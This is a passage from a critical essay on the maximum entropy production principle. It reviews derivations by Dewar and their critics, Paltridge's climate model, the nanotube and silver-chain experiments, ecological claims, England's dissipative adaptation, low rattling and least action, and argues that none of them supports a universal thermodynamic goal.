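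4. The densities and flows in step 1 were provisional. Dewar now lets them vary within the real external constraints, such as the sunlight that reaches a planet, and picks the values that spread the probabilities most widely. The spread is roughly ln W, where W is now the number of paths that match the average behaviour.
5. He assumes that W increases with entropy production. The widest spread then goes with the highest entropy production.

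This maximum can be finite because flows reduce the differences that drive them. If heat moves between two regions so easily that they reach the same temperature, the flow stops producing entropy.

In *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, Bruers (2007) tested step 5 on a simple model and found that W falls as entropy production rises. The model has many sites, but one link is enough to show the problem. At each tick of a clock, a parcel of charge hops right or left across the link, and a larger net flow produces more entropy. Over ten ticks, 252 sequences have five hops in each direction, with no net flow and no entropy production. Only 45 have eight hops to the right and two to the left, and only one has ten hops to the right.

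Bruers calculated that, near equilibrium, ln W equals a constant minus τσ/2, where σ is the entropy production. Under suitable constraints, Dewar's procedure then gives minimum entropy production, which is Prigogine's principle.

The same model shows why step 3 doesn't establish a maximum by itself. If hops to the right are slightly more likely, the most probable sequence is ten hops to the right. But the outcome will probably be a mixture, because there are many more mixed sequences.

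Paquette (2010), in *Comment on an information theoretic approach*, objected to an earlier part of the derivation. Dewar's constraints involve only the starting state and the average flows, so two paths that agree on these must be equally probable, whatever happens in between. Paquette applied this to a small particle knocked about by the molecules of a fluid. Suppose the particle starts at rest, speeds up, slows down and is at rest again after a fixed time. Its energy hasn't changed, so Dewar's formula gives the path the same probability whatever its top speed. But a higher top speed takes stronger kicks from the fluid, and in the standard theory of such motion the probability falls exponentially with the square of the top speed. If Paquette is right, repairing step 5 would not save the derivation, because the formula in step 2 is already wrong.

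### Dewar's 2005 derivation

Dewar (2005), in *Maximum entropy production and the fluctuation theorem*, described his earlier argument for maximum entropy production as less rigorous and offered a new one. For a single flow, it starts from a version of the fluctuation theorem in which an observed flow f is exp(2λf) times as probable as the reverse flow, −f, where λ acts as the force. Dewar then approximates the probabilities of different flows by a bell curve around the average flow, F. Combining this curve with the theorem gives λ = AF, where A is 1 divided by the curve's variance.

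With several flows, the same relation implies that the forces point in the direction in which dissipation increases fastest. This is Ziegler's condition, and Dewar derived the maximum from it. He claimed that the result did not require the system to be near equilibrium.

Grinstein and Linsker (2007), in *Comments on a derivation and application of the “maximum entropy production” principle*, confirmed Dewar's derivation up to the fluctuation theorem and found the error in the next step. The bell curve is accurate only for flows close to F. But the theorem compares f with −f, and both can be close to F only if F is close to zero. The derivation therefore works near equilibrium, where Ziegler's principle already held, and fails in the cases Dewar wanted to add.

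They illustrated the error with a version of the hopping model from an earlier draft of Bruers's paper. If F is the average flow as a fraction of the largest possible flow, the true force per hop is arctanh F, while Dewar's relation gives F/(1 − F²). These are 0.1003 and 0.1010 when F is 0.1, which is close enough for most purposes, but 1.47 and 4.74 when F is 0.9.

Bruers also concluded that this derivation works only near equilibrium. A third derivation, in the appendix to Dewar's 2005 paper, assumes that entropy production has an upper limit. Bruers asked why its constraints left out the steady-state condition, and he left the question open. He also pointed out that climate scientists use a different maximum principle from all of these, one that maximises the entropy production of one unknown flow rather than of the whole system. In 2007 he considered it an unproven hypothesis.

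None of this rules out a maximum principle far from equilibrium. Grinstein and Linsker wrote that Dewar's papers had not settled the question. But Tyler offered those papers as evidence for the stronger principle, and they don't support it.

### A law or a rule of inference

In *Maximum Entropy Production as an Inference Algorithm* (2009), Dewar changed his account of the principle, tentatively suggesting that it is equivalent to Jaynes's method and is not a physical principle. On this view, the method derives a prediction from physical assumptions, and if the prediction is wrong, the assumptions are at fault, hence the paper's subtitle, "Don't Shoot the Messenger". His 2003 paper already contained the idea that a failed prediction reveals an overlooked constraint.

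*Fluctuations, Trajectory Entropy, and Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production* (Seleznev and Martyushev, 2011) discusses both interpretations. Leonid Martyushev has defended the principle as a law of physics. He objects that Dewar's reinterpretation makes the principle impossible to refute, because every failure would then only show that a constraint was missing.

Kapustin's conduction model shows how much the constraints matter. He applied Jaynes's method to the momentum of the charged particle, using its average energy and average current as the known facts. The result is wrong even to first order in the electric field, because it makes the field's relative effect on the distribution grow in proportion to momentum rather than to its fourth power. This doesn't test Dewar's own procedure, which concerns whole paths. Dewar could also reply that Kapustin left out a relevant fact, but if you need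 to know the right answer before you can choose the constraints, the method hasn't predicted it.

Even if Dewar's reinterpretation is correct, it is bad for Tyler's argument, because Tyler can't get a universal utility function from physics without the interpretation that Dewar gave up. A rule of inference guides the person making the prediction. Someone who assigns a probability of 1/6 to each face of a die is maximising information entropy, but the die isn't trying to maximise anything. Similarly, a successful prediction from Dewar's rule would not show that a storm has entropy production as its goal.

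### Networks of states

Ray and Boyd (2025), in *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*, approached the old dispute more generally by studying systems that jump at random between a finite number of states at fixed rates. For each system, they compared the entropy production in the steady state with the lowest and highest values possible across all probability distributions over the states.

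The rate of entropy production has no finite maximum, because it is infinite at any instant when the system can jump into a state that has zero probability. This can't happen in a steady state, so no steady state maximises the rate. But this result doesn't affect Dewar's version of the maximum entropy production principle, which compares possible steady states only with one another.

The steady state has the minimum entropy production only if every state contributes the same amount. Ray and Boyd show how easily this condition fails in a system with three states, A, B and C. The energy falls by equal amounts from A to B and from B to C, and an outside source of energy drives the system from C back to A, much as in a laser. They varied the strength of the driving and found that the steady state had the minimum entropy production at only two settings. At one, the system was in equilibrium and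 produced no entropy, and at the other, all three steps of the cycle were alike.

Large networks came much closer to the minimum if they were dense, meaning that each state had direct links to a sizeable share of the others. In a sample of random networks with 729 states, entropy production in the steady state was typically only about 5% above the minimum. Spreading the probability evenly or at random across the states produced roughly twice the minimum. The entropy production of a dense network that starts from a random distribution will therefore usually fall as the network approaches its steady state, which is the opposite of what Tyler's thesis would suggest.

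In sparse networks, by contrast, with an average of four links per state, the excess over the minimum grew by orders of magnitude as the networks became larger. A single slow state can also cause a large excess in a dense network. To reach the minimum, the system would have to spend nearly all its time in that state, where almost nothing happens, but the real system keeps visiting the others. Living cells combine very fast and very slow reactions, so it is unclear whether the result for dense networks applies to them. Ray and Boyd acknowledge that their findings depend on how they generated the random networks.

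A system may also have several steady states. A heated fluid, for example, may either conduct heat or convect it. Some defenders of maximum entropy production claim only that such a system tends to end up in the steady state that produces the most entropy. In 2007, Bruers knew of no proof of this and doubted that it was true in general. Ray and Boyd cite research on both sides. Robert Endres, partly in work with Jacob Cook, reported that the steady state with the highest entropy production is statistically favoured, while Gianmaria Falasco and Massimiliano Esposito found that the states with the lowest entropy production are the most stable.

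## Tests in climates, circuits and ecosystems

Scientists used the maximum entropy production principle long before Dewar tried to prove it. In 1975, the atmospheric physicist Garth Paltridge applied it to the Earth's climate. Sunlight heats the tropics more than the poles, and winds and ocean currents carry some of the heat polewards. Paltridge wanted an easier way to work out how much heat they carry, because calculating it from the motion of the air and water requires a very large computer model.

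### Paltridge's ten boxes

His model divided the Earth into ten boxes, from pole to pole. Temperature, cloud cover and heat flow could vary, as long as the energy entering each box matched the energy leaving it. Many climates meet that condition, so he needed a rule for choosing one.

Paltridge found the rule, which was to minimise what he called entropy exchange, more or less by trial and error, as the planetary scientist Ralph Lorenz recounts in *The Lucky Engine* (2025). Entropy exchange is calculated by dividing each box's net gain of radiation by its temperature and adding up the results. The tropics gain heat at a high temperature and the polar regions lose it at a low one, so the sum is negative. Minimising it is the same as maximising the entropy that the atmosphere and oceans produce as they carry the heat.

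*Steady State of a Dissipative Flow-Controlled System and the Maximum Entropy Production* (Niven, 2009) describes this rule's predictions of the climate's temperature, cloud cover and poleward heat flow as quite accurate.

But Paltridge also assumed that heat rises from the surface by convection as fast as it can, and *Present and Last Glacial Maximum climates as states of maximum entropy production* (2011) calls this assumption critical to his model but questionable. The 2011 model drops it, along with Paltridge's treatment of clouds and ocean currents, and applies maximum entropy production to the vertical flows too. Niven counts the average air temperature at each height and the upward flow of heat among the principle's successful predictions, so the principle may not need Paltridge's assumption.

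Lorenz uses a version with only two boxes, which is easy to work through. The low-latitude box absorbs 300 watts of sunlight per square metre and the high-latitude box absorbs 170. If F watts per square metre flow from the first to the second, their temperatures, T₀ and T₁, satisfy

300 − F = cT₀⁴

170 + F = cT₁⁴

where c is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, the constant that relates a body's temperature to the heat it radiates. The flow produces entropy at a rate of F(1/T₁ − 1/T₀). These equations give the following climates:

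| Heat flow, F (W/m²) | Low latitudes (K) | High latitudes (K) | Entropy production (mW/K per m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 269.7 | 234.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 267.4 | 237.4 | 4.7 |
| 32 | 262.2 | 244.3 | 8.9 |
| 55 | 256.4 | 251.0 | 4.6 |
| 65 | 253.7 | 253.7 | 0 |

The temperatures are too low because the model leaves out the greenhouse effect. Entropy production is zero when there is no flow, and also at a flow of 65, which leaves no temperature difference. It peaks about halfway between, and Lorenz says the real Earth is near that peak.

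In 2001, he reported that the temperature contrast between equator and poles on Mars and on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, was also consistent with maximum entropy production. This held even though Mars has a very thin atmosphere and Titan a dense one, and the rates at which heat spreads across them differ by a factor of about a hundred.

This is impressive because the same rule worked on three very different worlds. But there is only one number to test for each world, and the two-box model predicts that it will fall near the middle of its possible range. Three rough matches to a prediction of "about half" are weaker evidence than they would be if the predicted value were surprising.

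### Rotation and friction

Paltridge's calculation leaves out the planet's rotation rate. Rotation produces the Coriolis force, which deflects winds sideways and makes it harder for them to carry heat out of the tropics. *Planetary Atmospheres as Non-Equilibrium Condensed Matter* (2011) illustrates the objection with simulations of three planets that differ only in day length: 100 Earth days, one Earth day and a fifth of an Earth day. The temperature contrast depends strongly on the rotation rate. Paltridge's rule would give all three the same temperatures, so it can be right about at most one of them.

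The principle works better when it is used to set only one part of a model. *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of circulation regimes in optically-thin, dry atmospheres* (2012) tested it in a circulation model whose equations already include rotation, and used it only to choose a setting for friction. The resulting estimate of entropy production was up to 5% too high, but it matched the effect of rotation fairly well. This suggests that the principle can supply a missing value in a detailed model, which is less than Paltridge hoped for.

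Lorenz admits that the principle is not yet securely established, and he offers a possible answer to the objection. Winds need mechanical power to overcome friction, and the heat flow F can supply at most F(T₀ − T₁)/T₀. This maximum power also peaks when F is about halfway to its limit. He takes the power lost to friction to be αF³, where α is larger for small, winding eddies than for one broad circulation. The winds settle where this loss equals the power supplied.

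A planet with a single kind of circulation would reach the maximum only by chance. The two-box model settles at a flow of about 11 if α is 0.001 and about 52 if α is 0.00001. It reaches the maximum only if α is about 0.00006.

Real atmospheres combine many kinds of circulation. Lorenz counted the possible combinations in models with two or three kinds and found that more of them lie near the maximum than far from it. If the atmosphere moves among these combinations, it will probably be near the maximum. Rotation and density then matter because they determine which circulations are possible. A planet that spins too fast, or has too little air, may have no circulation with low enough friction to reach the maximum.

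This is a better argument than the one Tyler took from Dewar, because it includes a condition under which the principle fails. But checking that condition requires studying the planet's winds, which the principle was meant to make unnecessary. The count also depends on treating every combination as equally likely, and Lorenz calls the range of flows in his three-part example entirely arbitrary. Nobody has shown that a real atmosphere divides its time this way.

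### Where the system ends

A separate objection is about which processes to count as part of the system, since the table includes only the entropy produced by moving heat polewards. Absorbing sunlight produces much more, as the physicist Christopher Essex pointed out, because the light has an effective temperature of about 6,000 K and turns into heat at about 250 K.

If you include the sunlight, the total entropy production for one square metre of each box is about 1.761 watts per kelvin with no flow, 1.771 with a flow of 32 and 1.774 with a flow of 65. The total keeps rising until the poles are as warm as the tropics. So the principle gives a realistic climate if you draw the boundary around the moving air and water, but not if you also include the sunlight.

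If underground electric heaters replaced the Sun and warmed each region as much as the Sun does, the winds would blow as before. This supports the narrower boundary, because the prediction shouldn't depend on how the heat arrives. The argument seems right, but it relies on knowing what drives winds. The principle has no rule for choosing the boundary, so someone applying it to an unfamiliar system would not know which answer to believe.

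The same difficulty arises within the climate. In *A Maximum Entropy Production Hypothesis for Time Varying Climate Problems*, Labarre, Paillard and Dubrulle (2020) modelled the seasons and got more realistic results by maximising only the entropy production of fast, turbulent flows and using an ordinary diffusion law for heat entering the ground. The modelled ground then warmed and cooled later than the air above it, as real ground does.

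The quantity Tyler calls universal changes between his examples. When he says rainforests are good at degrading energy, he counts the absorption of sunlight, which Paltridge's successful climate calculation has to leave out. If the climate maximises one of these quantities and a forest maximises the other, they are not evidence that self-organising systems all maximise the same thing.

### Maximum dissipation in a simple circuit

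Electrical circuits make the boundary easy to see. Connect a 10-volt supply to a 100-ohm resistor and then to a load, which could be a lamp, so that the same current passes through both. If the load has a resistance of R ohms, it receives

P = 0.25 × [1 − ((R − 100)/(R + 100))²] watts

The squared term can't be negative, so the load receives the most power when R is 100. The whole circuit dissipates 100/(R + 100) watts, which always rises as R falls.

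| Load (ohms) | Power in the load (W) | Power in the whole circuit (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If everything stays at the same temperature, dividing these figures by that temperature gives the entropy production. A load that could change its own resistance would maximise its own entropy production at 100 ohms, but to maximise the whole circuit's, it would have to reduce its resistance to zero, becoming a short circuit that dissipates nothing itself.

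### Carbon nanotubes

Alexey Bezryadin's group at the University of Illinois has built loads that do change their own resistance. In *Self-Assembled Wiggling Nano-Structures and the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production* (2015), Belkin, Hubler and Bezryadin suspended carbon nanotubes in toluene, which barely conducts. They put two electrodes a centimetre apart in the liquid and connected them to a voltage supply through a fixed resistor. At first the liquid's resistance was at least a thousand times the resistor's.

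The voltage pulled positive charge to one end of each nanotube and negative charge to the other. Opposite ends of neighbouring tubes attracted one another, and the tubes joined into chains that carried current. The chains often broke and re-formed. Sometimes a cloud of nanotubes stayed attached to one electrode and repeatedly extended "arms" to the other, in one case for about an hour.

The breaking and wiggling stopped when the liquid's resistance matched the resistor's, which is where the liquid dissipates the most power. Belkin and colleagues varied the resistor's resistance over a thousandfold range, and the liquid's resistance still tended towards it. They also averaged the distribution of dissipated power over ten measurements, and a peak grew at the maximum over time. They concluded that the state of maximum entropy production attracts the system.

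Runs failed if the voltage was too low, which let the nanotubes sink to the bottom, or too high, which stirred up the liquid and burned out the chains. Runs with too few nanotubes also failed.

A more ordinary explanation for the matching draws on a model that Bezryadin and others published in 1999, in which chains break if they get too hot. While the liquid has more resistance than the resistor, new chains increase the heat in the liquid, which can break them. Once the resistances match, further chains reduce the heat, so the breaking stops. The model predicts that growth then continues smoothly past the maximum. The nanotubes did continue past it, as their chains thickened and the liquid's resistance slowly fell below the resistor's. The maximum therefore looks more like the point where chains stop breaking than a state the system develops towards.

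### Competing silver chains

Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, repeated the experiment in isopropanol, using silver nanowires in some runs and silver flakes in others, with electrodes 6 millimetres apart. They could calculate the maximum before switching on the voltage, which is an important advantage because they couldn't adjust the constraints afterwards to fit the result.

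In one run, entropy production in the nanowires reached the maximum for the sample and stayed near it until the measurement ended, after about 5,000 seconds. The resistance of the flakes fell much further. In a run at 70 volts with a 500,000-ohm resistor, it dropped about a hundredfold after some 300 seconds, so the resistor then produced nearly all the heat. Entropy production in the whole circuit approached its maximum, while entropy production in the flakes fell almost to zero.

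The group had therefore changed the quantity it treated as the target. In 2015, Belkin and colleagues counted entropy production in the liquid alone, and noted that the liquid and resistor together never reach their maximum because that would require the liquid to have no resistance. Han and colleagues counted entropy production in the whole circuit, and accepted that it can approach the maximum without reaching it. Both experiments can appear to confirm "maximum entropy production" because the phrase covers two different end states.

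Over 21 runs with single samples of flakes, the final current averaged 96.6% of its maximum possible value. At a fixed voltage, this is also the percentage of the maximum entropy production. However, the average includes only runs in which a chain formed, and some silver samples never formed one.

The percentage is also less informative than it looks. With a 500,000-ohm resistor, a sample scores 97% once its resistance falls to about 15,000 ohms, though it still conducts poorly compared with metal. A copper wire between the electrodes would score almost 100% without any self-organisation.

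The main experiment connected two samples in parallel, so they always had the same voltage across them. In 14 of 15 runs, only one sample ended with a substantial current. At 300 volts, the highest setting, both formed chains and shared the current, with 54% of the maximum in one and 44% in the other. In one run at 130 volts, the first chain broke and the other sample took over.

Han and colleagues report an average of 97.6% for these runs and suggest that competition may bring the circuit slightly closer to the maximum. They acknowledge that the difference from 96.6% is within one standard deviation. It disappears when only runs under similar conditions are compared. All the paired runs used a 500,000-ohm resistor and at least 80 volts, whereas many of the single runs used a smaller resistor or a lower voltage. The eight single runs that meet both conditions average 98.0%.

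Their explanation of why only one sample forms a chain is convincing. If the supply is at 80 volts and the first chain lets through 98% of the maximum current, the resistor takes 98% of the voltage, which leaves about 1.6 volts across both samples. The flakes need about 40 volts to form a chain, so the second sample can't form one.

Han and colleagues treat this as evidence for a law, proposed by Rod Swenson, that systems select the path that produces entropy fastest at every moment. But the winning sample is the one that forms a chain first, and the experiments don't show that it would have been the better conductor. Two chains would also probably conduct better than one. Han and colleagues recognise that this is a problem for the version of the principle about final states, so they prefer the version about paths.

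A better test would keep the current constant instead of the voltage. A silver chain would then reduce the heat produced in the circuit, because the same current would pass through a smaller resistance. The flakes would probably still join up, since the voltage would be high at the start. If they did, the system would be moving away from maximum heat production, and the attraction between charged ends would explain both experiments.

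Another group studied metal beads that link into branching trees under high voltage. *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* reports that the trees in that study reached about the same conductivity despite their very different shapes. The current is therefore easier to predict than the shape of the tree, but this doesn't show that the current is the largest possible.

Han and colleagues also apply their law to civilisations, predicting that ours, if it survives, will inevitably use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun within 200 to 500 years. They extrapolate from an exponential curve through about two centuries of energy-use data. The silver experiments can't support this prediction, because the flakes had a fixed energy supply and no way to reach another.

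### Lotka's maximum power

Tyler credits his view of life to Alfred Lotka, but Lotka's principle is about power. In 1922, Lotka proposed that natural selection favours organisms that capture and use more of the available energy. In 1955, the ecologist Howard Odum and R. C. Pinkerton extended the principle to many living and non-living systems and made maximum power output the criterion for survival.

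In the circuit, the 100-ohm load receives the most power, and it receives exactly half of what the supply gives out. This is the 50% efficiency associated with Odum and Pinkerton's principle. The 1,000-ohm load is 91% efficient but receives only a third as much power. Similarly, an animal that wasted almost nothing might digest its food so slowly that a more wasteful rival outgrew it.

If all the useful work eventually turns into heat at a fixed temperature, the load produces the most entropy when it receives the most power. The whole circuit, however, produces the most entropy when it is short-circuited. An organism in the equivalent state would burn through its food as fast as possible and get no useful work from it. Lotka's principle is therefore a poor foundation for Tyler's, unless Tyler counts only the energy that organisms put to use.

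### Forests and microbes

In the 1990s, Eric Schneider and James Kay argued that ecosystems develop so as to degrade sunlight more completely. They cited aircraft measurements that showed mature forests were cooler than clearings. A joule of heat carries more entropy away from a cool surface than from a hot one, so a mature forest seems to produce more entropy from each joule of sunlight.

Forests are cool largely because their leaves evaporate water, and the measurements are good evidence that they do this well. The measurements are weaker evidence that forests reach a maximum, because Schneider and Kay compared them with barer land and did not calculate the most that any vegetation could achieve. The forest's advantage also shrinks if the system's boundary includes the atmosphere, because much of the heat from a hot clearing also escapes to space from cold air high above it. How much sunlight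 each surface absorbs then becomes more important.

Joseph Vallino, who studies the chemistry of ecosystems, has built the principle into models of microbial communities. The models treat each community as a network of chemical reactions and divide its resources among the reactions in whatever way produces the most entropy over a chosen interval. He uses an interval rather than a single instant because cells, unlike a fire, can store energy and prepare for changes.

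One of Vallino's models has two connected layers of water. Maximising entropy production across both layers gives a higher total than maximising it in each layer separately, so the two rules favour different communities of microbes. Vallino's version of the principle is more precise than Tyler's because he specifies the time interval and region over which entropy production is maximised. But he has to choose them, so a good fit would support those choices as well as the principle. It is also unclear why microbes in one layer would give up growth to increase entropy production in the other.

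Sawada, Daigaku and Toma (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution*, go further and argue that the principle explains the origin of life. In their model, molecules that help copy one another multiply exponentially once they are concentrated enough, and entropy production rises with them. This explains why entropy production would rise quickly, but doesn't show that it reaches the highest possible value. Exponential growth isn't unique to life either, since forest fires also grow exponentially.

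Their review also cites data suggesting that heat production, relative to body size, increased as animals evolved from single cells to mammals and birds. But it also cites Ichiro Aoki, who measured entropy production over the lifetimes of organisms and proposed that periods of maximising it alternate with periods of minimising it. If Aoki is right, an organism doesn't have one target for its whole life.

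### Grazed grass and stored food

Grazing and storage are the most obvious difficulties for Tyler's claim about ecosystems. One critic raised the example of cropped grassland, and Tyler countered with oil drilling and air travel. The same critic pointed out that living things also build up stores, such as acorns and fossil fuels. Tyler answered that organisms eat their stores too.

Animals eat acorns fairly soon, so the answer works if you measure entropy production over a year. But much of the world's coal comes from plants that died about 300 million years ago, and nearly all of its energy stayed in the ground, producing almost no entropy, until people began to burn it.

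The critic then asked for predictions, such as how much of the Earth's surface should carry out photosynthesis, or whether our descendants should use up the solar system's resources quickly or slowly. Tyler replied that the principle is statistical and, like natural selection, can help with such questions without making them trivial. But the second law of thermodynamics is also statistical, and it still gives definite answers, such as that you will never see the milk in your coffee gather back into a drop.

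Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) argue in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* that storage is central to life. They accept that whirlpools and convection cells dissipate energy as fast as their materials allow, and say that these patterns therefore undermine themselves by using up the differences in temperature or pressure that keep them going. A living thing also depends on self-organising processes, but it has to stop them before they run out of fuel.

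They illustrate this with an imaginary virus-like particle, which they call an autogen. It works as follows:

1. Two catalysts each speed up the production of the other, so both multiply for as long as their raw materials last.
2. The reactions also release a by-product, whose molecules fit together into a shell.
3. The shell is most likely to form where the catalysts are multiplying fastest, and it closes around some of them.
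4. The trapped catalysts can't reach any more raw material, so the reactions inside stop.
5. If something breaks the shell where there is raw material, the reactions start again and build one or more new shells.

The shell makes the catalysts stop multiplying before they use up their materials and drift apart, and lets them start again later. While the shell is closed, the autogen produces almost no entropy, even if fuel surrounds it.

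This raises a difficulty whether or not one accepts Deacon and García-Valdecasas's further claim that the autogen has a genuine purpose. Tyler could reply that by waiting, the autogen spreads further and produces more entropy in the long run. That may be true in some places, but the shell would close in the same way even if the autogen produced less entropy in total.

Real organisms also wait. Sawada and colleagues treat forms of life with very little metabolic activity as a response to surroundings that can no longer drive them hard enough. That explanation doesn't cover the seeds of many trees, which fall in autumn onto soil warm and wet enough for them to grow but won't sprout until they have been through a cold winter. A seedling that came up in October would start using energy sooner, but the first hard frost would probably kill it.

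## Other physical candidates, from absorbed work to least action

Anything that copies itself has to produce some entropy. The physicist Jeremy England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a lower limit on how much:

βq + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here q is the average heat released in making one copy, and β is the inverse temperature, 1/kT, so βq is the entropy this heat adds to the surroundings, in units of k. Δs is the change in the system's internal entropy, in the same units, and the system includes the replicator's food. On the right, g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and δ is the rate at which a new copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from. If copying is a thousand times as fast as reverting, making each copy has to produce at least ln 1,000 units of entropy, or about 6.9.

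A process can be much more probable than its reverse only if it produces entropy, as in the fluctuation theorem that Dewar used. Bacteria divide all the time, but nobody has seen one turn back into the nutrients it grew from, so division must produce a lot of entropy.

England pointed out that, of two otherwise identical replicators, the one that releases more heat has the potential to grow faster. The formula sets only a minimum on the heat released, so it doesn't imply a drive to release heat. For example, an uncoupler makes a bacterium burn more fuel and grow less, which is consistent with the formula. A replicator can also grow faster without releasing more heat, because the minimum depends only on g/δ, the ratio of its copying rate to its reversion rate. If it copies itself and reverts ten times as fast, its net growth rate is ten times as high for the same minimum heat.

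A more durable molecule therefore has to release more heat to copy itself at the same speed. England considered an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour by forming one new bond. Such a bond lasts about 4 years in water, so the reaction has to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and it actually releases about 10. The same bond in DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16. The reaction can't supply that much, so a DNA version couldn't copy itself as fast.

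England also estimated a minimum for *E. coli*, from the tiny probability that all the bonds between amino acids in a cell's proteins would break by themselves. The bacterium releases roughly four or five times this minimum. But Kolchinsky objects in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) that bacteria don't die this way. About one in 2,000 dies per generation, and at that death rate the minimum is only 7.6 units of entropy, while a real division produces about 330 billion.

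Kolchinsky also argues that no replicator can have both a constant rate of copying and a constant rate of reverting to its ingredients. If copies mostly reverted by themselves, new ones would also mostly form by themselves, without a parent. This objection concerns replicators and doesn't affect England's general relation between entropy and irreversibility, which *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives in a different way.

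### Work absorbed and released

In 2015, England proposed a broader idea, dissipative adaptation, which applies to any matter driven by an outside source of energy. A push can carry particles over a barrier into a new arrangement. If they then release the energy as heat, they probably won't regain enough to cross back, so the change tends to last. After many pushes, the matter should tend to be in arrangements whose formation absorbed and released a lot of work. *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019) describes the outcome as a configuration that has become efficient at absorbing and dissipating work.

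However, an arrangement that took a lot of work to form does not have to keep absorbing work. A dent in a car door lasts because the metal turned the energy of the collision into heat, but the dented door absorbs no more work afterwards. Which arrangement forms also depends on its energy and on how easily the particles can reach it.

Jordan Horowitz and England simulated random chemical networks in 2017. Only rare combinations of concentrations let a network be driven strongly, yet the networks tended to move over time into states finely tuned to the drive. This is evidence that matter can become matched to its energy source without natural selection. It doesn't establish that energy absorption reaches a maximum, or that absorption rises in every driven system.

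In some systems, absorbed work falls. If you sprinkle sand on a vibrating metal plate, the grains bounce off the moving parts and collect along the lines where the plate is still. Jacob Gold and England found something similar in 2019 when they simulated a spin glass, a kind of disordered magnet, in a changing magnetic field. The magnet came to absorb less work from fields it had been exposed to before, but an unfamiliar field raised the absorption again. To use absorbed work as an optimisation target, you would need to know in advance whether a given system will end up absorbing more or less.

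### Low rattling

The sand is a good introduction to a later theory from England's group. In *Low rattling*, Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021) proposed that driven systems spend most of their time in the arrangements that the drive jostles least. They started from how small particles in a fluid drift from hot regions to cold ones, where they move about less and so get stuck.

To measure the rattling, R, of an arrangement, you start the system there, let it run briefly and record how far it moves in each direction. You repeat this and calculate the covariance matrix, C, a table of how much the movements vary and how they vary together. Then

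R = ½ ln det C

where det C, the determinant, measures how widely the movements are scattered. The predicted probability of the arrangement is proportional to exp(−γR), where γ is a constant for each system and is usually close to 1. If γ is exactly 1, an arrangement whose movements are scattered over twice the volume is half as probable.

Rattling measures disorder, so a large but regular swing adds little to it. A system could therefore absorb a lot of energy while its rattling stays low.

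Chvykov and colleagues tested the theory with small robots. Each had three links, 5.2 centimetres long, joined by two motorised hinges. The arms didn't touch the table, so a robot on its own couldn't move across it. The experimenters put three robots inside a ring, where they could push one another, and programmed them all to repeat the same arm movements every two seconds.

The robots did not attract one another, but they fell into several repeating "dances", which occasionally broke up at random. In simulations of the same set-up, the group spent more than 99% of its time in 0.1% of the possible arrangements. Another pattern of arm movements produced largely different dances. When the robots switched at random between two patterns, only the arrangements that both patterns favoured persisted. The theory had predicted this, and it also predicted how probable each arrangement would be.

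Brief measurements predicted the long-run behaviour, which is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the result afterwards. But Chvykov and colleagues state several limits. The theory assumes that the motion is too messy for any overall symmetry or constraint to simplify it, and it can fail if energy varies between arrangements about as much as rattling does. Specially constructed systems also break the rule. In the hardest test, the group of three robots, γ departed from 1.

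*A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states* (Calvert and Randall, 2023) models a system as a set of states with random jumps between them, and explains when the rule works. In this model, the equivalent of rattling is the logarithm of the rate at which the system leaves a state. The time it spends in a state depends on the length and number of its visits. Suppose visits last ten minutes in state A and one minute in state B, but the system visits B a hundred times as often. It then spends ten times as long in B, although it leaves A more slowly. The rule works if the number of visits varies little between states, or if the states with longer visits are also visited more often. For one kind of random network, the correlation between the logarithms of the rule's predictions and those of the true values is about 0.71.

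No other local measurement can work for every driven system either. Calvert and Randall (2025) explain in *Correlation thresholds in the steady states of particle systems and spin glasses* that a change in one part of a system's range of states can alter the relative probability of states in another part. You can't always detect that from brief runs near the states you want to compare.

Calvert (2026), in *Boltzmann-like occupation of nonequilibrium steady states on dense disordered networks*, proves that the rule becomes exact in very large networks with many random links. These networks can produce a great deal of entropy and a network in equilibrium produces none, yet both divide their time between states in almost exactly the same way. Entropy production therefore does very little to determine how much time these networks spend in each state.

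Calvert also shows that such networks don't always come close to minimum entropy production, although Ray and Boyd's did. In one example, the ratio of actual to minimum entropy production keeps growing as the network gets larger.

### Least action

The principle of least action compares whole paths. For a simple mechanical system, the action is kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over the time the path takes. Suppose you throw a 1-kilogram ball straight up and catch it at the same height one second later. It rises about 1.2 metres, and the action of its path is about −4 joule-seconds. The action would have been zero if the ball had stayed at the height of your hand for the whole second, or if it had followed a similar curve to twice the height and returned in the same second.

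In this example, the real path has the least action, but the principle requires only that the action be stationary, meaning that a tiny change in the path barely changes the action. Similarly, a tiny step barely changes your height at the bottom of a valley or at the middle of a mountain pass, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others.

A weight hanging motionless from a spring can be a case like the mountain pass. Between any two moments, one conceivable path keeps the weight at its resting point, and others take it away and bring it back. If the moments are less than half the period of the spring's natural oscillation apart, staying still has the least action. If they are further apart, some of the other paths have less action, but the weight still stays at rest.

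To use the principle of least action, you also have to specify where and when the path starts and ends. The principle ranks paths between those fixed end points, so it doesn't give the system a state to seek. In its basic form it leaves out friction, which is an important part of any storm.

### Ants and action efficiency

In *Why and How do Complex Systems Self-Organize at All*, Brouillet and Georgiev (2024) try to turn least action into a law of self-organisation. Their measure, average action efficiency, rises as the average action per event falls, where an event might be one trip between two points in a network. They propose that the state with the least average action per event is the attractor for self-organisation throughout the universe.

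In one simulation, ants walked between a nest and some food, laying a scent that spread and evaporated. Each ant's direction wobbled at random. Long trails formed early and broke up into shorter ones. Small colonies tended to get stuck with a curved trail, while larger ones explored more and found straighter trails, though never a perfectly straight one.

The simulation illustrates well how ants can find a short route without a leader. But they find it by following scent, because a programmer gave them that rule. Other rules could keep them on a long route without breaking any law of mechanics.

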